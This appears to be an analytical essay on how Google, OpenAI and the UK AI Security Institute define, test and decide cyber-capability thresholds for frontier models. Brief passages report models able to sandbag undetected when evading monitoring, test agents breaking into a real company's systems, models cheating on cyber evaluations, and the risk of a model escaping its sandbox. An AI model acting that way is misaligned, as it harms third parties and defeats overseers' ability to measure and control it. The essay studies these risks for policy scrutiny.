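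Outside testers found signs of that kind of saving in an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google considered similar to the final one. Their tasks were based loosely on ATT&CK and the Unified Kill Chain. The model was faster than human baselines at certain jobs, including well-defined uses of tools and basic reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and did better on easy tasks than on hard ones. Google's security team judged these findings consistent with its own but did not name the testers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that without their names, readers could not tell whether the testers were reputable. He argued that outside testers should be able to confirm Google's basic claims when a model comes out.

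### How Google rewrote the cyber threshold

Google has published four versions of its framework. The cyber thresholds in each, paraphrased, are:

| Version | Date | Cyber thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2024 | Automating opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations; enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks |
| 2.0 | February 2025 | An autonomy level; an uplift level requiring significant help with high-impact attacks and at least a tenfold cut in their overall cost or resources |
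| 3.0 | September 2025 | An uplift level requiring enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | The same uplift level, with "additional" meaning compared with a world without generative AI |

Version 2.0 required a tenfold cut ("an order of magnitude") in the cost of an attack. This fit the cost survey and the proposed cost differential score, which also measure danger by how much an attacker saves. The test in version 1.0 was about who could attack, so giving an amateur the ability to shut down a power grid would have met it whatever the attack cost.

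The current wording, "additional expected harm at severe scale", has an advantage over the tenfold cut in cost because it refers directly to harm, which matters more. A tenfold saving may add no harm if it goes to a government that would have paid the full price anyway, while halving the cost of ransomware for thousands of gangs might add a great deal, yet only the first would meet the tenfold rule. Google gives a similar reason for the change, saying that it now assesses real-world harm more directly and focuses less on capability in isolation.

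But the change made the threshold much harder to check. Anyone with access to the model and some willing security professionals could at least try to find out whether it made a set of tasks ten times cheaper. To estimate expected harm, they would also need figures such as the number of attackers and the damage done, on which Murray and colleagues' experts disagreed most. The framework also doesn't put a number on "severe", so two people could agree on every estimate and still disagree about whether a model had reached the CCL.

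The tenfold rule was not easy to apply either. Google never published an overall cost score for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and without an overall estimate of how much the model saved an attacker, it could hardly say whether the saving was tenfold. The old wording's main use was to give outsiders a specific threshold to debate.

Google also dropped the autonomy level. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records tests against both Cyber Autonomy Level 1 and Cyber Uplift Level 1. The model reached neither level but crossed the alert threshold for uplift. The Gemini 3 Pro report, written under version 3.0, covers only uplift. The ability to attack weakly defended companies autonomously therefore no longer has its own threshold, and counts only if the expected harm is severe. This is a little awkward because Google's best evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was below the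 uplift level came from a test of what the model could do by itself.

Google kept the name "Cyber Uplift Level 1" but changed its definition between version 2.0 of its framework, which applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and version 3.0, which applied to Gemini 3 Pro. Google reports that both models met an alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1 and that neither reached the CCL, but it judged them against different definitions. The change of wording made no visible difference to the cyber result, though a similar change may have affected Google's results for biological and chemical risks. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold in those tests, while Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new one, which Google describes as better calibrated to real harm.

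Version 3.1 introduced a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level, for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. Google created one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and another for models that might evade human oversight, but none for cyber. The omission seems strange, since cyberattacks often cause significant harm without being catastrophic. A model that helped criminals rob thousands of small firms might belong in this tier.

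### From a score to a decision

Security experts at Google review the benchmark results and decide whether a model has reached the CCL, with no automatic score cutoff. Experts also shape the evidence before this review.

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google began by modelling the threat, studying more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure. One or two experts per attack estimated what each stage had cost, much as in the earlier survey, and the team estimated how much of each stage AI could foreseeably automate. If a stage makes up an estimated 40% of an attack's cost and AI could automate half of it, the estimated saving is 20% of the attack's total cost. The automation estimate is a forecast, so nobody can check it against records of past attacks. Google then used both sets of estimates to interpret the test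 scores.

Under Google's framework, expert assessments and other information may also inform the alert threshold, alongside test results. When a model crosses the threshold, the company prepares a response plan, which normally means applying safeguards. But if Google thinks the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may include updating the threshold. This is sensible if the original level was too low. It would also be a convenient way to avoid acting on a warning, and only the company's reasons for the change could show which had happened.

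The CCL finding itself includes a safety margin for gaps in the tests and threat models. If the experts cannot rule out that a model has reached the CCL, Google labels it "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly. This rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is below the CCL. Someone still has to decide how improbable it must be that a model has reached the CCL before the experts can rule it out.

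Under its framework, Google considers a model's risk acceptable if the model is below every CCL. It approved Gemini 3 Pro on this basis, though it kept the model's cyber safeguards as a precaution. Google can still release a model that reaches a CCL if an internal governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. The company must also write a safety case, an assessable argument that it has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level.

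The governance body may consider, among other factors, what other companies have already released. Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. This partly undoes the CCL's baseline, which is a world without generative AI. A model can reach the CCL even if other models already have, but the release decision may then compare it with those models.

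This reasoning has some merit, because withholding a model does little good if attackers can soon use an equivalent one. But if every developer reasons this way, each can cite the last release to justify its own, and the least careful company sets the standard for the rest. Google acknowledges part of the problem when it writes that some safeguards help society much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

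The framework makes a similar trade-off over model theft. Google recognises that well-resourced governments might want a model that had reached the cyber CCL, but it recommends security designed mainly against insiders and well-resourced non-government groups. It argues that automated defence and social adaptation would limit the damage from a stolen model, so the benefits of stronger protection would probably not outweigh the harm to innovation. This is a judgement about how quickly defenders can adapt, which tests of Gemini's hacking skills cannot settle. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

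### Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

Google reached the same conclusion about Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next Pro model after Gemini 3 Pro. In a model card excerpt reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses AI companies' policies, Google reports that the model had more cyber capability than Gemini 3 Pro and had met the alert threshold, but did not provide the uplift needed for the CCL.

Google's framework describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than CCLs, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all met the cyber alert threshold without reaching the CCL. Over the same period, the number of hard challenges solved nearly doubled. Either the alert threshold was set far below the CCL, or the CCL is much harder to reach than the hard challenges suggested. The 13 failures on end-to-end attacks favour the second explanation, at least for Gemini 3 Pro.

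Google's position changed in the autumn of 2026 with its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon. In the opening summary of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Zvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google describes a significant step up in capability over earlier Gemini models. Google says it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" Cyber Uplift Level 1, where "unmitigated" means without safeguards.

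Google says it cannot rule out that Argon is approaching the CCL, but it almost certainly means something more serious, because the same summary describes a potential for significant uplift in high-impact attacks and new safeguards introduced in response. The alert threshold is meant to show that a model is approaching the CCL, and Google had placed Gemini 3 Pro above that threshold a year earlier, so the literal reading would be a weaker statement about a stronger model. Still, "approaching" the CCL is different from "cannot rule out being at the CCL", which matters because the framework requires a safety case only when a model has reached the level.

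More broadly, Zvi complains that he often had no way to tell what a score in the 217-page report meant, and he found the table of thresholds sloppy and confusing. He also sees all the leading developers moving towards holistic assessment, in which a company runs many tests and then makes an overall judgment. He thinks this works if the company has a strong safety culture and fails completely if it does not. He thinks the practical decisions so far have been reasonable, but that no developer is willing to commit to anything.

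That seems a fair description of the Gemini cyber threshold. When Gemini 3 Pro failed every end-to-end challenge, readers could at least see the main evidence and argue about it. A statement that Google cannot rule something out gives them much less to evaluate, although it may well be more honest about what the tests can show.

Argon also performed well on work that resembles the early stages of an attack. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), the security company Wiz tested its ability to probe live web systems without seeing their source code. Argon beat an earlier Google model, 3.8 Flash Cyber, at mapping the systems, finding vulnerabilities and producing evidence that they were real. Google also says that Argon found a critical flaw, missed by earlier frontier models, in healthcare software used by hospitals around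 the world. These results come from Google and its partners, and beating an older model does not show how much an attacker would save. But they make it harder to assume that the expensive early stages are still beyond Gemini.

Google responded by releasing Argon in steps. It first offered a version without cyber guardrails to a group of trusted defenders, and planned to release the model to paying developers and subscribers after strengthening the safeguards against misuse. The framework allows this because a small private release may carry far less risk than a public one. The early release gives defenders a head start in finding and fixing flaws, but preventing misuse by others depends on how well Google chooses the defenders and how well the public version's safeguards hold up. The Argon report therefore has separate sections on how much cyber misuse the safeguards cover and how well they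 withstand attempts to get around them.

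## OpenAI's High and Critical cyber thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, rates a model High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The only higher level is Critical. Google instead defines its cyber threshold by expected harm, so bottlenecks affect its decisions only through the tests and estimates that inform them.

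A model can reach High or Critical by carrying out whole attacks or by being good enough at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first Critical model, and every result it cited as evidence concerned vulnerabilities and exploits.

### Two levels, each with two routes

OpenAI is concerned here with severe harm, by which it means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic losses running to hundreds of billions of dollars. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of such harm. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind, with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, the routes to each level are:

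| Level | End-to-end route | Vulnerability route |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | Automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities |
| Critical | Devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a broad goal | Finding zero-days and building working exploits for them, at all severity levels, in many hardened critical systems, without human intervention |

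This wording comes from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. However, OpenAI repeated the Critical definition almost word for word when it assessed Astra.

Strictly speaking, High has only one condition, the removal of bottlenecks. OpenAI introduces the two routes with the word "including", so they read as examples, and a model could presumably qualify in another way. For instance, a model that let one fraudster hold convincing phone calls with ten thousand employees at once would remove a bottleneck to scaling without finding any vulnerabilities. A model can reach Critical, however, only by meeting one of the two conditions in the Critical definition.

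The levels also address different risks. High covers the risk that automation will multiply existing kinds of attack and upset the balance between attackers and defenders, which is close to what Rodriguez and colleagues call throughput uplift. Critical covers operations that use new zero-days or new methods, which OpenAI considers the most serious threat because they are scarce and hard to predict.

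If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must protect it against theft, add safeguards against misuse before releasing it, and add safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. OpenAI has promised to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model.

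### One relieved stage can be enough

Because the routes are joined by "or", a model can be useless at most of an attack and still reach High. A model that automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice qualifies even if it can't write an email that Ruth would open, find its way around the construction firm's network, or recognise the bid. Most of the work of discovery and exploitation belongs to weaponization, so a large enough improvement at that one stage is sufficient.

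A model that easily found flaws in popular software would relieve the delivery bottleneck too. Such a flaw is present on every computer that runs the same version, so one discovery can serve thousands of attacks, and some flaws let an intruder in without anybody opening anything. In the bridge case, effortless weaponization did not make delivery more reliable because the thieves had one target and their attack relied on Ruth.

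OpenAI also has to consider attacks by its own models. It warns that a model able to get around its monitoring and its sandboxes (isolated environments for running programs) could compromise the company's ability to control every other risk. A model already running on OpenAI's computers doesn't need to email anyone to get in, so exploiting vulnerabilities may be most of its attack. In July 2026, agents running one of OpenAI's hacking tests attacked a real company, breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

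Using "or" also changes which mistakes a developer is likely to make. Suppose a developer tests each route separately, each test misses a dangerous model 20% of the time, and the errors are independent. If a model is dangerous by both routes, an "or" threshold misses it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), while an "and" threshold would miss it 36% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). However, "or" produces more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags a harmless model 10% of the time, the "or" threshold flags it 19% of the time and the "and" threshold 1%. "Or" is therefore the better choice if missing a dangerous model is much worse than restricting a harmless one.

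Even so, both High routes require automation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on version 2, objects that the High definition is vague and that AI might give human attackers an enormous boost before it automates anything. This is a good objection, because a model could cut the thieves' preparation from ten days to two and still need one of them to guide it throughout. The uplift would be large, but a strict reader could say that the model had automated nothing. The commentary also considers misuse relatively low-stakes when people can reach a model only through the developer's own service, because the developer can withdraw the model once it notices the misuse.

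OpenAI later described High in a way that partly answers the objection. In December 2025, TechInformed reported, OpenAI said a High model could either develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" complex, stealthy intrusions. Assisting an intrusion is much easier than automating one, but the vulnerability condition became stricter, since the framework's "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities could include known flaws that many companies have not yet fixed. That condition also became harder to distinguish from Critical, which mainly adds that the model must succeed against many critical systems and without human help.

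### GPT-5.3-Codex and the use of precaution

OpenAI gave that description while preparing for its first High model. GPT-5 had scored 27% on a set of CTFs in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI expected the trend to continue and announced it would plan and test as though each new model could be High.

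In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It chose the High level as a precaution, not because it had found that the model removed a bottleneck. CTF scores alone could hardly have supported such a finding, because a CTF has a planted solution and usually no defenders, whereas the High definition concerns hardened targets and vulnerabilities of practical use.

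The precaution was still reasonable. CTF scores had nearly tripled in three months, so a company that waited for firm evidence might have got it only after release. Refusing some security professionals' legitimate requests also does much less harm than giving criminals the tool. However, precaution makes the label less informative, because an outsider who learns that OpenAI treats a model as High can conclude only that OpenAI thinks the model might be High.

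The framework allows for this kind of decision. OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen beforehand to indicate that a model may have reached a capability level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for deeper studies, such as attacks by human experts or outside evaluations. The group uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests are, to make a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

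A model that passes every test for a level may still not be assigned that level, because the group can discount a high score that it distrusts. OpenAI can also treat a model as having reached a level when it hasn't passed every test. In biology, for example, OpenAI treated Astra as High although it passed the indicative thresholds on only three of the four tests for that level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on testing that accompanied Astra's release. If a model fails every test, the group may conclude that it is below the level but does not have to.

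A model's failure on a test does not prove that it lacks the capability. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since attackers may later find better ways of using it. A model might also underperform deliberately, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI had not seen Astra choose to hide its cyber skills, but a developer that relies on low scores has to consider the possibility.

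### How Astra became Critical

OpenAI placed Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. In its report on the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI explained that Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets.

To classify a model as below Critical, OpenAI has to rule out both routes. Sol's failure at end-to-end attacks rules out one. Ruling out the vulnerability route depends on the difference between pieces of an exploit and a working exploit. That difference may be small in practice, because an expert could put the pieces together, but the definition excludes this case by requiring success without human intervention. Sol could therefore be below Critical and still save a skilled attacker a great deal of work.

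The decision on Astra took less than a month. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI cited internal tests from the previous few days and expert assessments, but published no scores. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all agentic use of Astra for risky actions. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as "preliminary".

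By 1 September it was enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three sets of results. The first came from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known vulnerabilities. Astra scored 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*.

OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, which would make a perfect score less impressive. It therefore built a second test from 20 serious vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, that their discoverers had disclosed between June and August 2026. According to The Indian Express, Astra's knowledge ends on 30 April, so it should not have learned about them in training. Astra did much better than Sol while producing far less text. It also found and exploited two zero-days, although the test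 was about known flaws.

For the third set of results, experts tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown vulnerabilities in both and turned them into working exploit chains, which combine several flaws. One chain broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. The other gave an ordinary user account complete control of the operating system.

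These expert tests are the best evidence for the vulnerability route, because Astra had to find and exploit flaws in real software. The results match parts of the definition well, since the exploits worked, they used zero-days, and taking over a computer is about the most severe result a flaw can have. But the definition requires success in "many" critical systems, and OpenAI describes one browser, one operating system and a component of another browser. OpenAI may well have tested more, but outsiders cannot easily check, because publishing a full list of unfixed flaws would be reckless.

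The requirement of no human intervention is also hard to check. In its plain-language explanation of the Critical level, OpenAI says that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a person to guide some steps. The announcement does not report how much the experts helped. Astra easily meets the definition if they only chose the software and started the model, but it might not if they suggested where to look.

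### The stages that the evidence leaves out

Neither of Astra's exploit chains is a complete intrusion. The browser attack begins when somebody opens a file, so an attacker would still have to get the file to Ruth and persuade her to open it. The operating system attack begins from an account on the machine, so the attacker would already need access to the machine. The published results do not cover researching a victim, keeping control of a compromised network, avoiding its defenders, or working out which files are worth stealing.

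Because of the "or", OpenAI could find Astra Critical without showing that the model could complete an attack. The end-to-end route needs different tests. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes one such test, a simulated company network with no entry point planted in advance.

Deception has no clear place in OpenAI's thresholds. OpenAI mentions social engineering under "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. This is a "research category", which OpenAI studies but does not assign High and Critical levels. Deceiving people is a bottleneck in many real attacks, but a model that became very good at tricking employees and stayed mediocre at everything else would meet neither named route to High. It could qualify only under the general wording about removing bottlenecks.

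OpenAI also doesn't explain what "hardened" means in either definition, or how it differs from "reasonably hardened". The word could describe software whose makers have spent years removing flaws, or an organisation whose staff quickly notice intruders. A company could run a well-secured browser but have nobody watching its network. Sensible people could disagree about whether the bridge firm's email filters make it reasonably hardened.

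For the vulnerability route, OpenAI seems to mean well-protected software. This standard changes over time because developers now use AI to find and fix flaws in their own software. If browsers become much harder to break into, a model will need to be more capable to meet the same threshold. Tests on a fixed set of old vulnerabilities would not reflect that change, which is one more reason to prefer tests on current software.

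The online commentator on version 2 also thought the Critical threshold sounded extremely high. Less than seventeen months after publishing the definition, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached it. Fast progress explains much of this, since what Astra did would have been astonishing in April 2025. But OpenAI may also have read the definition more loosely than the commentator did, because "many" and "without human intervention" are open to interpretation.

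### What the Critical decision changed

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and promised to halt development until it had specified good enough safeguards. Its response in August 2026 was more limited. OpenAI says it paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It delayed a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place.

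This fulfilled the promise only if those requirements count as the Critical standard. The promise was also weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI writes the standard that ends the halt. The decision did delay parts of the model's development and release, and it restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after declaring it Critical. This was consistent with the framework, which allows the release of a dangerous model if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also uses separate systems to detect and block misuse. The 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse would be worrying if refusals were the only protection. Reaching a capability threshold makes such safeguards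 obligatory but does not show how well they work.

### GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2

Several more models have since reached Critical. One is GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, which OpenAI made available to a small group of approved customers in November 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reported that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated only High. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classed as high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

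These numbers make it much more plausible that such models can produce many zero-day exploits. Firefox is also a hard target by any ordinary definition. One of its senior engineers, quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), called it one of the most hardened and scrutinised codebases in the world, and earlier AI models had already helped to secure it. But the hundreds of Linux flaws are all in one system, and the totals do not show what the model could do unaided, because researchers worked with it.

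GPT-6 Cyber was Critical even though it scored only 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified vulnerability in a remote target. GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1%. This is consistent with the vulnerability route to Critical, because an attacker with hundreds of flaws to choose from can fail to exploit most of them and still succeed.

Help Net Security also describes a trial that covers more of the attack chain. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, put an OpenAI model on a simulated power plant network and gave it almost no information. The model distinguished the industrial equipment from the office computers, then found two zero-days in engineering software, exposing the settings that protect the plant's equipment. Exploring an unfamiliar network is one of the skills missing from the published case for Astra. This was a single trial described by an OpenAI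 partner, so it is better evidence that a model can do this than of how reliably it does so.

The two main models in OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, also meet the Critical cyber threshold, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), which Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He suggests that OpenAI should perhaps add a higher level to test for, now that its models have reached the top one. At present, a model could become several times better at attacking computers without triggering any new commitment.

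It is already hard to tell how much the models are improving. The UK AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier of cyber capability. Irregular, the company that built Google's challenges, found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Zvi reads the results as a moderate gain. OpenAI tightened access within the Critical level. At launch, it planned to offer the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cyber requests only to a smaller, separately approved group.

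## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests AI models before their release, builds cyber ranges in which a model must carry out a multi-stage attack by itself. Before April 2026, no model had finished either of AISI's first two ranges. By December, two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range in every run that went to completion.

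These results are good evidence that models can now link the stages of an attack, which tests of single skills cannot show. They are much weaker evidence that a model could do so without getting caught, because no human defenders were watching the networks.

### Three ranges

The Last Ones simulates a corporate network. It has about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to get through, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

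Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. The model has to get through ordinary office computers before it reaches the industrial ones.

AISI planted vulnerabilities in both ranges and arranged them into a route, so it knows an attack is possible and can number the steps. Tests on both ranges start once the intruder has access to the network. In the bridge case, the test would start after Ruth opened the document.

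Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The model has to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows computers, and the range has no planted route to that goal. AISI spent five months on the range with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network's protections include separate zones for office, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that automatically guards individual machines.

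Leaving out a planned attack route makes the test more realistic, since real companies do not deliberately build one into their networks. But it makes a failure harder to interpret, because Zero Energy may have no route to find, whereas a model that fails The Last Ones has missed one that exists.

### Separate skills and whole attacks

AISI built its ranges because a real attack can require dozens of steps across many machines, which even expert-level CTFs do not test. An intruder has to remember what they learned hours earlier and notice when a plan has stopped working.

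Models that score about the same on separate tasks can perform quite differently on a whole attack. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reported that it solved more than 85% of AISI's "apprentice" tasks, about the same as several other leading models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It was also the first model to finish a run, and it finished 3 of its 10.

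Part of this contrast arises because the apprentice tasks are too easy. Every good model solves most of them, so a better one has little room to score higher.

That explanation does not work for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. On 70 separate tasks of varying difficulty, AISI found it comparable to Claude Opus 4.5. On The Last Ones, it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the strongest cyber models of its time. Anyone who relied on the separate tasks would have overestimated how much of an attack the model could carry out by itself. AISI treats the comparison on ranges as weaker evidence because it has many separate tasks and only a few ranges.

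The published completion rates for The Last Ones are:

| Model | Date of AISI's report | Runs finished |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at some point during its development. The two figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 come from different announcements. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported the first, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported the second as part of the institute's latest testing. AISI probably ran the model again. It may also have used a different version, since the chart of these results in The Decoder labels OpenAI's curve "GPT-5.5-Cyber".

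The discrepancy hardly matters, because ten runs are too few to distinguish the two figures. A model that finishes a quarter of its runs on average would finish two of ten about 28% of the time and three of ten about 25% of the time.

Even the rise from 3 to 6 for Mythos Preview could be partly luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good and their nine successes fell at random among the twenty runs, the later checkpoint would get at least six of them about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower results are better evidence of improvement, because the later checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 runs and the early one never did. A developer therefore cannot assume that test results for one checkpoint still hold for the next, even when both have the same name.

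### Finding the step where a model stalls

A model's bottleneck is the step where its runs keep ending. GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model AISI had tested. (Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes.) It kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, so the next step is the first place to look for its bottleneck.

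Averages are less helpful because they combine finished and unfinished runs. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, about two thirds of the attack, across ten runs. The three finished runs account for 96 of the 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6. The early checkpoint seems to have either got past the difficult middle of the attack and finished, or stopped not far beyond halfway.

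The steps are not equal in size either, so a model that completes 16 of 32 has not necessarily done half of the work.

When a model stalls partway through a range, the result also doesn't show how well it would have done on the later steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck among the office computers. Its failure was therefore no evidence about its skill at attacking the industrial equipment behind them. A power company reassured by the result would have been relying on its office network to keep intruders out, and within weeks a later checkpoint had got through both parts of the range.

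Testing stages separately can show which other stages would stop a model once somebody had solved the one that stops it first in a whole-attack test. For example, AISI could start a model at the industrial equipment, as if it had already got through the office network, and find out whether the later steps would stop it.

AISI warns that when a model stalls, the record of its steps does not show whether it lacked the skill for the next step or could not keep a long plan going. A tester could help find out by giving the model that step by itself. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the skill, and an attacker would have to get it from a person or another tool. If it succeeds, the problem is more likely to be planning, which better software for managing the model could fix for many attacks at once. A planning problem should worry a developer more, because the model already has the dangerous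 skills.

Evaluators also have to check for cheating, because a model that exploits a flaw in the test may get credit for a stage it could not have completed legitimately. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### How a larger token budget moves the stall

How far a model gets also depends on how many tokens it may use. Testers normally set a limit, partly to control costs. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per run, and its average progress was still rising at that limit.

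A small token budget can make a step look like a bottleneck when it isn't one. For example, a model that needed 2 million tokens for each of the 32 steps would stop after step 5 every time on a budget of 10 million, and a tester might wrongly conclude that step 6 is difficult. With a budget of 100 million, the same model would finish the attack with 36 million tokens left.

To avoid this mistake, testers can check whether the model was still completing steps when the tokens ran out. If it was, the result is only a lower bound on what it can do. If it had spent tens of millions of tokens without getting any further, it had probably met a real obstacle. AISI therefore recommends plotting a model's performance across a range of budgets instead of reporting one score.

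The distortion is worst for long attacks. AISI finds that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled human would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for some week-long tasks. Within one attack, a low token limit affects the late stages most, because the early stages have already used up the tokens. Finding and copying the bridge bid might look much harder for a model than it is, just because it comes last.

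Testers also cannot make up for a low token limit by running the model more often. Ten runs of 10 million tokens use as many tokens as one run of 100 million, but if an attack needs at least 30 million, all ten will fail.

Newer models also gain more from a large token budget than older ones do. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens on separate tasks, the best models AISI had tested could complete tasks that would take a human expert roughly 2 hours, with an 80% success rate. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased that to roughly 14 hours. A developer who compares successive models at the same low limit could therefore miss much of the improvement, and might discover too late that a model had crossed a capability threshold.

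Attackers can easily afford these budgets. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Twenty hours of human work would cost about $5,000 at the $2,000 a day that Google's cost survey assumed for an expert. None of the four models finished the attack, so the lower cost was not a saving, but at these prices a criminal group would have little reason to stop at a limit that a tester chose for convenience.

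AISI finds that more tokens help most when a model can check its own work, and may help less when feedback is missing or delayed. An attacker can usually tell at once whether an exploit works, but may not learn that defenders have noticed him until they lock him out. Triggering an alert has no consequences in The Last Ones, so a model can keep trying until it runs out of tokens.

### Zero Energy falls at the first attempt

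AISI staff had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, the institute announced that two such models had solved it.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

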